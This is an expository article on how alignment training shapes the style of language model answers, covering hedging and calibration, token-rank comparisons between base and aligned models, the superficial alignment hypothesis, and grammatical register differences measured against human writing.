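# How alignment training shows in the style of model answers: structure, moderate wording and expressed uncertainty

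## What does it mean for alignment to show in the form of an answer?

Large language models are programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT in two phases. First, a model learns to continue all kinds of text. Then, in a phase researchers often call alignment, it learns to answer people in ways they approve of. Alignment affects both which requests a model refuses and how its answers read. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, list polished phrasing, hedging, affirming phrases and highly regular structure as marks of the resulting style.

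Two answers printed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) show the difference. One is from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had been through only the first phase of training, and the other is from InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further. Both models were asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's answer was that the pumpkin is a strong magnet, so it pulls the cannonball in, and the ball bounces off. InstructGPT's answer began, "There is no way to accurately predict what will happen". It then listed factors that "might" matter, including the weight of the ball and the material of the pumpkin, and ended with some "more likely possible outcomes".

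InstructGPT's answer moves from a general statement to factors to outcomes. Its wording is mild, with outright destruction listed last, after the pumpkin falling over or cracking. It hedges in nearly every clause, although the paper notes that the pumpkin would very likely explode. GPT-3's answer was wrong but expressed no doubt. OpenAI chose the question to illustrate a fault and didn't prompt GPT-3 into a question-answering mode, so the two answers illustrate a tendency but don't measure it.

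The second phase does not always make a model express doubt, either. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which comes from the same base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Its answer is tidy and complete, with no hedging.

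### How developers make an aligned model

The first phase produces a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual failures, in which the model repeats the question, invents further ones, adds background, or answers in a form people don't like. The model may still know the answer, and a well-chosen prompt can make it write in an assistant's style without further training.

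Recent base models may be trained "only to continue text", but some of that text already resembles an assistant's answers. The Allen Institute for AI has documented every stage of training for one model family. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material in which the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The base model is therefore trained on assistant-like text before anyone trains it as an assistant. Other makers' base models may have been trained on such text by accident. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out training on other models' output for Llama or Mistral, and treats an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, as relatively free of it. If base models already have some of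 the assistant's style, comparing them with their aligned versions will understate how much the whole process of making an assistant changes their prose.

Everything after the base stage is *post-training*. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to questions by predicting them token by token. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other language models, so a new assistant can pick up the style of an earlier one.

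Then come preferences. People, or other models standing in for them, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices developers train a *reward model*, which reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number. The usual form assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

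Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that people chose tend to score higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. The formula doesn't distinguish good information from an agreeable manner, so if judges tend to pick better-organized or more modest answers, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for organization and modesty. OpenAI suspected that this had happened with InstructGPT, whose labelers had instructions to reward epistemic humility.

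Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Many training recipes also include reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, for instance whether a maths solution ends in the right number.

The order of post-training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released stages of two open models. OLMo 2 goes from imitation to preference optimization to checkable tasks, while Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before preference optimization and adds a further alignment stage at the end. According to *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Llama 3.1 had no reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that several of the newest recipes involve training a set of specialist models and then distilling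 them into one. "Post-training" therefore refers to a phase whose contents vary, and a finding about one maker's model may not carry over to another's. The phase can be short. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, it took about nine days, compared with about 47 for the base stages.

### What "aligned" means

Here, an *aligned model* is one that has been post-trained, so the term describes how the model was trained. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses it this way for one model in each of its 120 pairs, and *The Neutral Mask* calls the whole family of post-training methods "alignment training".

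Alignment also has other meanings. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in older language technology it meant matching the words of, say, a Chinese sentence to those of its English translation. Today the word more often suggests agreement with human values, but *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the research rarely defines values and in practice encodes people's preferences in a reward function. These meanings can conflict. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) measures how well models predict human behaviour, calls this "behavioral alignment", and finds that aligned models score lower on it than their base models in almost every comparison.

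If an aligned model writes more cautiously than its base model, that shows only that training changed its writing, not that the model has good values. *The Neutral Mask* argues that training left partisan structure intact inside the model it studied, even though the model's answers appeared neutral.

### Style and content

To attribute a difference in style to post-training, researchers hold as much else constant as they can. Anand and colleagues gave a base model and its aligned version the same human-written openings, from news, fiction, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and kept only continuations within 20% of the original's length. They then ran detectors of machine-written text on the continuations. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the aligned continuations and 9.2% of the base ones, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Both kinds of text came from machines, so the gap reflects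 something that post-training added, but detector scores don't show what that was. A detector developed mainly on the output of chat assistants would also be likely to miss base-model text, which may widen the gap.

The same study also ran a second test that didn't use a detector. For each position in a text, the researchers found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of public writing from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. Human text had the highest average in all five genres, base-model text came next and aligned text came last.

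Two continuations of one news story may report different events even if they share an opening and a length. For some features, such as expressed uncertainty, no experiment could hold the content fixed, because changing the feature changes the claim. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" can be recast as a labelled entry, "Year of opening: probably 1932", which changes only the format. It can also be made stiffer, as in "In all probability, the bridge commenced operation in 1932", and the claim stays much the same. But deleting "probably" commits the writer to more. If the bridge opened in 1933, "The bridge opened in 1932" is false, whereas the original sentence allowed for that possibility.

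Headings and bullet points can mostly be treated as style, but hedges are both style and content. An editor who removes them to make a model sound less like a machine may change the answer's meaning.

### Register, hedges, boosters and disclaimers

A *register* is the variety of language that suits a situation. For example, "Gonna be late, sorry" suits a message to a friend, while "I regret that I shall arrive late" suits a letter to a court. Register is a property of a whole text and shows in many small choices.

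*Epistemic markers* are more local. They are words or phrases that show how committed a speaker is to a claim. A *hedge* weakens the commitment ("perhaps the bridge opened in 1932"), and a *booster* strengthens it ("the bridge clearly predates the war"). The strongest boosters, such as "absolutely", are called maximizers. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) adopts a distinction linguists make between two kinds of hedge. "The bridge opened around 1932" makes the claim itself less exact, so it is still true if the year was 1933. "I think the bridge opened in 1932" keeps the claim exact but shows less commitment to it.

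People also hedge when they have no doubt. A colleague who knows a date is wrong may say "You might want to check that date", which is a *politeness hedge*. It uses the same "might" as a sincere expression of doubt, so a program that counts words can't distinguish the two. A *disclaimer* is a standing caution about the answer or its source, such as "I am not a doctor". The same disclaimer can accompany a correct statement or a wrong one.

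How much doubt a phrase conveys is something one can ask readers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had five people rate sentences from 0 to 100 for confidence. Some of its published examples:

| Wording | Range of ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that …" | 85–95 | 90 |
| plain statement, no marker | 70–85 | 78 |
| "I would say …" | 55–70 | 62 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been …" | 45–65 | 55 |
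| "I cannot confirm …" | 25–45 | 35 |

Each row has only one sentence, so the exact values mean little. But the plain statement was well below 100, and readers differed by up to 20 points on the same words.

### Calibration, and three things to keep apart

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A model that gives 100 answers at 80% confidence is well calibrated at that level if about 80 are right, and overconfident if only 60 are.

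A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give readers no idea which answers to check. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) imagine a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Another model might give 50 answers at 90% confidence and get 45 right, then give 50 at 30% and get 15 right. It is also perfectly calibrated and right 60% of the time, but readers can tell that the second group needs more checking. Yona and colleagues call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination. One common measure of it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the studies they review, the figure is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions,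 so even a good estimate of a model's confidence only roughly separates right answers from wrong ones.

Arguments about hedging go astray when they run together what a model says, how sure it is and how often it is right.

An answer's wording can be scored for decisiveness. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) uses a numerical score, because a yes-or-no label would not distinguish a faint hedge from a heavy one. The paper studies doubt expressed in the answer itself rather than a separate report of confidence such as "61%".

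Measuring a model's *intrinsic confidence*, or how sure it is of an answer, requires something other than the answer's wording. "Sure" is shorthand here and doesn't imply feeling. The usual method is to ask the same question many times and check how much the answers agree. To find out how often the model is right, we have to compare its answers with an outside source of truth.

Suppose a model is asked 20 times when a bridge opened and answers 1932 in 19 of them. "The bridge opened in 1932" reflects that consistency. "It may have opened in 1932, though this is uncertain" understates the model's confidence, and the hedge seems to be there out of politeness. If the true year is 1930, the plain answer is wrong but still conveys the model's confidence accurately. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. If the 20 answers had instead been scattered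 over a decade, the plain answer would overstate the model's confidence even if 1932 were correct.

*Faithful hedging* means that a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. If a study finds that a model's hedged answers are wrong more often than its plain ones, it has linked wording to accuracy but has not shown that the hedges follow the model's confidence. The model might have learned to hedge on the kinds of question that people find hard.

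## Which words change when a base model is made into an assistant?

In December 2023, Lin and colleagues examined the answers of aligned models one token at a time to find out whether post-training changes a base model's answers throughout or only in a few words. They used Llama 2 and Mistral, open models from that year that exist in both base and aligned versions.

The aligned model first answers a question, taking its most probable token at every step. The researchers then give the base model the same question plus the first part of that answer, and the base model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sorting these probabilities gives the rank of the token that the aligned model actually wrote. For the token $o_t$ at position $t$ in an answer to question $q$, this "base rank" is

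$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ in } P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

A position counts as unshifted if the base model also ranks the aligned model's token first. Ranks 2 and 3 count as marginal, because the base model would still be likely to produce those tokens when sampling. Ranks beyond 3 count as shifted. The comparison then adds the aligned model's token to the context, whatever its rank, and moves to the next position.

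Suppose someone asks for the smallest breed of dog, and the aligned model answers, "Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the Chihuahua." If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the base ranks might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Thank | you | for | asking | ! | The | smallest | breed | is | the | Chihuahua | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
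| Base rank | 40 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One token is shifted, two are marginal and nine are unshifted. The fact the user wanted is among the unshifted tokens, as in a similar example from Lin and colleagues.

The researchers' actual figures were close to these. Over 1,000 test questions, 77.7% of the tokens written by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model were also the base model's most likely token, and 92.2% were among its three most likely. The researchers put the shifted share at 5–7% across three pairs of 7B models. One of the aligned models was trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences and the other two only through imitation, but mostly the same words shifted in all three.

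Most of those words are typical of an assistant's style. Some open the answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "glad"), and some set up a list ("Here", "including", the numeral 1). "However", "sorry" and "cannot" introduce cautions and refusals. The fragment "Rem" is the start of "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. The shift also shrank as an answer went on. After about five tokens, the aligned model's choice had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions, and near the end of an answer the base model often gave that choice a probability close to 1.

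### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These counts seemed to confirm the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had proposed earlier that year. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in the base stage, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". These are separate claims, and evidence for the first doesn't establish the second.

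If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. The questions varied widely, but the answers shared one style. The team took many of the answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, leaving out any that were very short, very long or in the first person. They wrote another 200 themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

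People then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. A thousand examples had produced a competitive assistant, though people still preferred GPT-4's answer in most cases.

Lin and colleagues went further and trained nothing. Their method, URIAL, puts a set of general instructions and three worked examples in front of the user's question, about 1,000 tokens in all. They rewrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT, so that a typical one restates the question in a friendly way, gives a numbered list with a topic and details for each item, and ends with a short summary. One example asks how to torture a friend who stole some money, and its answer declines sympathetically. OpenAI models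 then scored the results from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety:

| Base model | Question in a plain template | With URIAL | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

When the researchers gave Llama 2 7B examples with plain answers instead, it scored only 3.18. Most of the gain therefore came from the restyling and the instructions, rather than from the mere presence of examples. The factual accuracy score also rose, from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with restyled ones, although neither prompt contained facts about the test questions. The longer answers may have included more correct material, or the automatic judge may have overrated the accuracy of confident, orderly answers. People agreed with the automatic judgments in 87.8% of paired comparisons, but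 they may make the same mistake.

URIAL did less well when *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) retested it on MT-Bench, a benchmark that scores the first and second turns of a conversation separately. On the first turn, the prompted base models scored slightly below the official aligned versions, except for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which were both in the original study. On the second turn they did significantly worse, perhaps because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation.

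Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked how closely a prompted base model can reproduce what its aligned version writes. They first looked at how the two differ when neither gets special help. On short controversial questions, Llama 2 7B averaged 37 words and mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version averaged 412 words and mostly presented both sides. Much of the useful content in the long answers also turned up in the base model's output, scattered over several attempts. On this account, post-training taught the model to collect what it could already say into one answer. ("Overton pluralism" in the title means covering a range of reasonable views in a single reply.)

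Then they gave the base model increasingly informative prompts. For each question they drew five answers from it and measured how much the vocabulary of the closest one overlapped with that of an aligned answer. On open-ended questions from the LIMA collection, the best prompts reached an overlap of 0.33, compared with an average of 0.34 between two answers from the aligned model. On the controversial questions the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

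Lake and colleagues conclude that aligned behaviour can be recovered from base models without further training. But their most successful prompts included a summary of the aligned model's own answer to the same question. They also took the closest of five attempts, which favours the base model. The experiment shows that a base model can produce an answer like the aligned model's when steered towards it, but not that it would have found the content unaided.

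### What the token counts miss

In Lin and colleagues' test, the base model predicted each token with the earlier part of the assistant's answer already in its context. In the dog-breed example, "Thank you for asking!" is five tokens long, but only "Thank" counts as shifted, because "you" is the obvious next word for any model trained on a lot of English. Lists work the same way, since a base model given "1." and an item will usually supply "2." The count of shifted tokens therefore includes the token that begins a polite phrase or a list but misses most of the stylistic tokens that follow.

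A base model working alone would rarely reach these positions. Its first choice matches 77.7% of the aligned model's tokens, so it differs at roughly one token in every four or five. A base model following its own first choices would therefore usually depart from the aligned answer within a sentence, and everything after that could differ. The shift may fade because post-training mainly affects how answers open, or because the base model has by then seen enough of the aligned answer to imitate it. Lin and colleagues note that base models behave very similarly to aligned ones when given a suitable beginning.

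Comparing ranks can also miss a change in how often a word appears. If a base model gives "However" a 30% chance at some point and the aligned model gives it 95%, the word may be the first choice of both, so the position counts as unshifted. Over many sampled answers, the aligned model will still use the word there about three times as often. Words that post-training has taught a model to avoid are even harder to detect, because the ranked tokens come only from the aligned model's answers. Researchers have to compare texts that both models wrote freely to find out whether aligned models drop slang or extreme wording, or differ in grammar.

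The label "stylistic" is misleading for shifted words such as "sorry" and "cannot", which can decide whether the user gets an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that base models normally comply with harmful requests more often than aligned models do. When the researchers forced both to start with the opening words of a refusal, the gap narrowed considerably, because a text that begins by refusing usually goes on refusing. In the Llama and Gemma models they studied, base and aligned probabilities also differed much more over the first few tokens than later. A rank count would show almost all of a refusal as unshifted, even though the user gets no answer.

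One token can also determine whether an ordinary factual answer is correct. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the aligned Mistral model in Lin and colleagues' study began its answer with "No" and was wrong, while the base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name.

### How much does post-training add?

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) later tested the hypothesis without counting tokens. It adapted only the last step of a base model, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. This made the model safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the fully aligned model on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The paper concludes that alignment isn't merely superficial.

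Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that nobody had defined the hypothesis well enough to test it. They propose to measure how much information it takes to get a given performance out of a model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\delta$ for the target score on a task $T$, the remaining complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

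$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\,\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so the measure can compare LIMA and URIAL directly. The hypothesis is then that, given a base model, a short program is enough for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

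Some programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model's score to 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. Without help, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. URIAL-style prompts gave only modest gains, and the best scores needed much longer programs. For the 7B Olmo 3 base model, the best mathematics score needed about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. The post-training data had included training material for that test, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

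Vergara-Browne and colleagues count this as support for the hypothesis. But they call a change "superficial" when adapting the model takes little information, and their tasks include mathematics and translation. Such a change can still affect the substance of the answers.

How fast a model learns each may separate style from substance better. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites 2024 work by Raghavendra and colleagues, in which formatting and style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples while reasoning kept improving with more data. The 2026 study found a similar division in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where a minimum of imitation taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. This result comes from one small model, and the researchers leave reasoning outside their test domain to future work.

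### Models trained to reason

Lin and colleagues warned that coding and mathematics might still need real training. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to make models that reason at length, and several groups have run token comparisons on these models.

How many words shift depends heavily on the kind of post-training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained one 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning for correct final answers mostly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So". Imitating a larger model's solutions shifted many more kinds of word, including some irrelevant to the task. The versions trained by imitation also became worse at following instructions, scoring about 42% on a test where the base model scored 69.2% and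 the reinforcement-learning version scored 70.0%. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' ranking method to a similar pair of training methods and also finds that reinforcement learning changes the model's word choices much less.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, provides the best test of whether a few words can matter. It compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with two versions trained by different reinforcement-learning recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. The base and trained models gave almost identical probabilities for the next token at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. By the reasoning of 2023, this similarity would make the training look superficial.

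The team then let the base model write solutions to competition problems and replaced its token with the trained model's choice only where their probabilities differed strongly. It also ran the swap in reverse, putting base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the results were:

| Model writing the solution | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
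|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with SimpleRL tokens | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, with base tokens | 5% | 26% | about 8% |
| Base, with DAPO tokens | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO, with base tokens | 10.1% | 45% | about 8% |

Changing a few per cent of the tokens could produce or remove the whole gain in accuracy. Unlike a rank count, the swap is an intervention, with the base model writing the rest of the solution itself. A human reader would often have thought the original word and its replacement interchangeable. A small number of changed tokens therefore doesn't show that only the style changed.

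The results support the other half of the hypothesis better. Even where the probabilities differed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. The team concludes that reinforcement learning mostly steers the base model toward lines of reasoning it could already produce.

Reasoning models also have their own stylistic words. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took solutions from a 32B model trained to reason in the manner of DeepSeek-R1 and checked how often much smaller models would have chosen the same tokens. Ordinary base and chat models disagreed with the large model on about 20% of tokens after the first part of a solution, and then the disagreement rose again to about 30%. Disagreement between an ordinary chat model and its base kept falling,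 as Lin and colleagues had found. The difference in size could explain some of the disagreement with the large model, but not all of it, because a small reasoning model trained on similar data agreed closely with the large one throughout.

Most of the disagreement came at the beginnings of sentences, and it often involved words such as "wait", "alternatively", "perhaps" and "maybe". "Perhaps" and "maybe" look like hedges, but they occur in long passages of reasoning, where "perhaps" may introduce a step to try and need not weaken any claim in the final answer.

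## Do aligned models write in a different register?

An aligned model continuing a podcast transcript may write sentences like those in a magazine article. Counting shifted tokens would miss most of this change, so researchers let base and aligned models write freely and count the grammatical features in their text.

For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues collected 12,000 English texts of six kinds: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first passage to six models, asked them to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared each continuation with the second passage. Four of the models were from the Llama 3 family, a base and an aligned version in each of two sizes. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini,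 both aligned. Some models refused or gave unusable answers, which left 8,290 texts with a continuation from all six.

A program counted 66 linguistic features in every passage. The list is based on work by the linguist Douglas Biber, who described registers by the features that tend to occur together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in stories and rare in contracts. An unusual count for one feature may be a quirk, but when the counts for a group of features rise or fall together, the register has probably changed.

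### Participles and nominalizations

The first of two features that stood out is the present participial clause, in which an "-ing" verb adds another action to a sentence. GPT-4o used two in one sentence about a fight: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."

The second is the nominalization, a noun made from a verb or an adjective, often with an ending such as "-tion", "-ment" or "-ness". "The company agreed to pay them, so they relocated" has no nominalizations, while "The company's agreement on payment enabled their relocation" has three and describes the same events with a single verb. An aligned Llama model used four in one sentence: deforestation, destruction, pollution and consumption.

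For GPT-4o, the rates relative to human writing were:

| Feature | Invented example | GPT-4o's rate (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Hearing the alarm*, she ran." | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "the storm *that closed the bridge*" | 2.6 |
| Nominalization | "the *development* of the town" | 2.1 |
| Phrasal coordination | "*strength and courage*" | 1.9 |
| Agentless passive | "The bridge *was closed*." | about 0.5 |

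Despite its misleading name, the second feature is a relative clause in which "that" is the subject. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) gives the example "The graphs that are presented above".

A ratio can look large when a feature is rare, so Reinhart and colleagues also compared each gap with how much the feature varies from text to text. GPT-4o's average gap was 1.38 standard deviations for participial clauses and 1.23 for nominalizations. Gaps of that size would normally show up in most individual texts, as well as in the average.

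Researchers can see what post-training changed in the Llama models by comparing the base and aligned versions, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-4o. The Llama base models used participial clauses, nominalizations, phrasal coordination and "that" clauses at rates close to those of people, while the aligned versions overused all four, as GPT-4o did. Across the aligned models, participial clauses appeared at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times. The larger Llama models were no closer to human writing than the smaller ones.

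Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations. The aligned Llama models overused "palpable" and "unease". The base models' most overused words were mostly the result of chance repetition. The smaller base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one continuation repeated the name 308 times.

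Reinhart and colleagues then tested whether grammar alone can identify the writer. They trained a classifier to identify which of seven sources a passage came from, using its feature counts. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model, and it mistook only 4.2% of model texts for human ones. A simpler classifier, which had to distinguish one model's texts from human ones, was right about 75% of the time for the Llama base models and over 90% for the aligned ones. A more flexible classifier did better on the base models too, so base models don't write exactly like people either.

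Aligned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when the original was informal speech. This style doesn't quite match any human register. Academic articles also use many nominalizations, but they combine them with many agentless passives, which GPT-4o used half as often as people did. Aligned models also differ from one another. Both GPT-4o models used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, while every Llama model used them less often. This was true of the Llama base models too, so post-training can't be the only cause.

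These differences also don't fully carry over to every kind of text. When Reinhart and colleagues tried their classifiers on abstracts of scientific preprints, some of them written by the older GPT-3.5, accuracy dropped sharply. The classifiers trained on aligned models still did better than chance, but those trained on Llama base models did not.

The two main features also appear in later open models. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares texts by Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with human texts in several registers, including conversation, academic writing and creative writing. All the models used more participial clauses and nominalizations than people did in every register, except for the Qwen models in creative writing. All of them also used longer words. Other features appeared in only one register, such as split infinitives in academic writing.

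### Distance from human wording

Feature counts can only show differences in the features someone chose to count. Anand and colleagues compared the matched human, base and aligned continuations using two measures that don't need a list of features.

One measure is *overlap density*, the average length of the word runs that a text shares with a large collection of human writing. If the text $t$ has $N$ words, and the longest run that starts at position $i$ and also occurs in the collection $C$ is $\ell_i$ words long, the density is

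$$\rho_C(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

Suppose the text is "The bridge opened in heavy rain". The collection contains "The bridge opened in" and "in heavy rain", but no longer run that joins them:

| Word | The | bridge | opened | in | heavy | rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run starting here | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The lengths add up to 15, so the density is 15/6, or 2.5. If the whole sentence occurred in the collection, the lengths would run from 6 down to 1 and the density would be 3.5.

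The averages for the real continuations were:

| Genre | Human | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| News | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |

The human column is too high to serve as a target, because the collection includes the sources of some of the originals, so those texts partly match themselves. Base models' scores may also be inflated, because a model trained on a news story may reproduce part of it when given the opening. In news, a quarter of the words in base continuations fell within runs of ten or more words that occur in the collection, compared with 12% for aligned models. The gap between base and aligned text was smallest for opinion pieces, whose sources the collection covers less well. Aligned models clearly reuse less existing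 wording, but part of the difference may be due to less recitation of training text rather than a change in register.

The other measure was whether AI-text detectors flagged the continuations. Pangram flagged nearly all the aligned ones but few of the base ones. Anand and colleagues ranked seven detectors by how well they separated human text from aligned text. Pangram was right 98.2% of the time, GPTZero 90.9%, and the weakest, RAIDAR, 54.2%, little better than chance. The more accurate detectors generally showed a wider gap between aligned and base text.

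The ranking partly produces that pattern, because detectors score well in it by recognizing aligned prose. A good detector can therefore measure how closely a text resembles assistant output. Its low scores for base-model text don't mean that a reader would think a person wrote it.

### Training or task?

Base and aligned models are usually used for different tasks. Much of what assistants write is explanation, which differs from stories and chat whoever writes it. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that this difference in tasks, rather than alignment training, causes the assistant's style.

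The argument starts from the mix of documents in a base model's training text. Headings and numbered lists are rare in the mix as a whole but common in formal exposition. A model that learned the mix perfectly would therefore produce many of them when asked for exposition. Some features also reinforce themselves. A first list item makes a second likely, whereas a semicolon has little effect on what follows.

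To test this, Mahapatra gave models 15 essay tasks, such as a detailed analysis of remote work, and collected 1,000 answers from each model. A program counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". Dividing each feature's rate by its rate in a sample of training text gives an *amplification ratio*, where 1 means no change. Four base models had an aligned counterpart, and their average ratios were:

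| Model pair | Base | Aligned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. All four p-values are well above that. Mahapatra concludes that alignment neither creates nor amplifies the divergence.

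The numbers don't support that conclusion. The average rose in three of the four pairs, more than doubling each time. A high p-value can mean that there is no effect or that the noise is too large for the test to detect one. Here the noise is very large. In the aligned OLMo model, headings had a ratio of about 2,097. Divided by 24 features, that ratio contributes 87 of the 104.6 points in the average, and the other 23 features together contribute about 17. In Mahapatra's own check, three structural features (headings, bullet points and numbered lists) account for 98.4% of the variation in the models' overall scores. When one or two features dominate the average like this, even a consistent change in the others would be hard to detect.

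There are also too few pairs. Even if all four averages had risen, a test based only on the direction of change would have given a p-value of 0.125.

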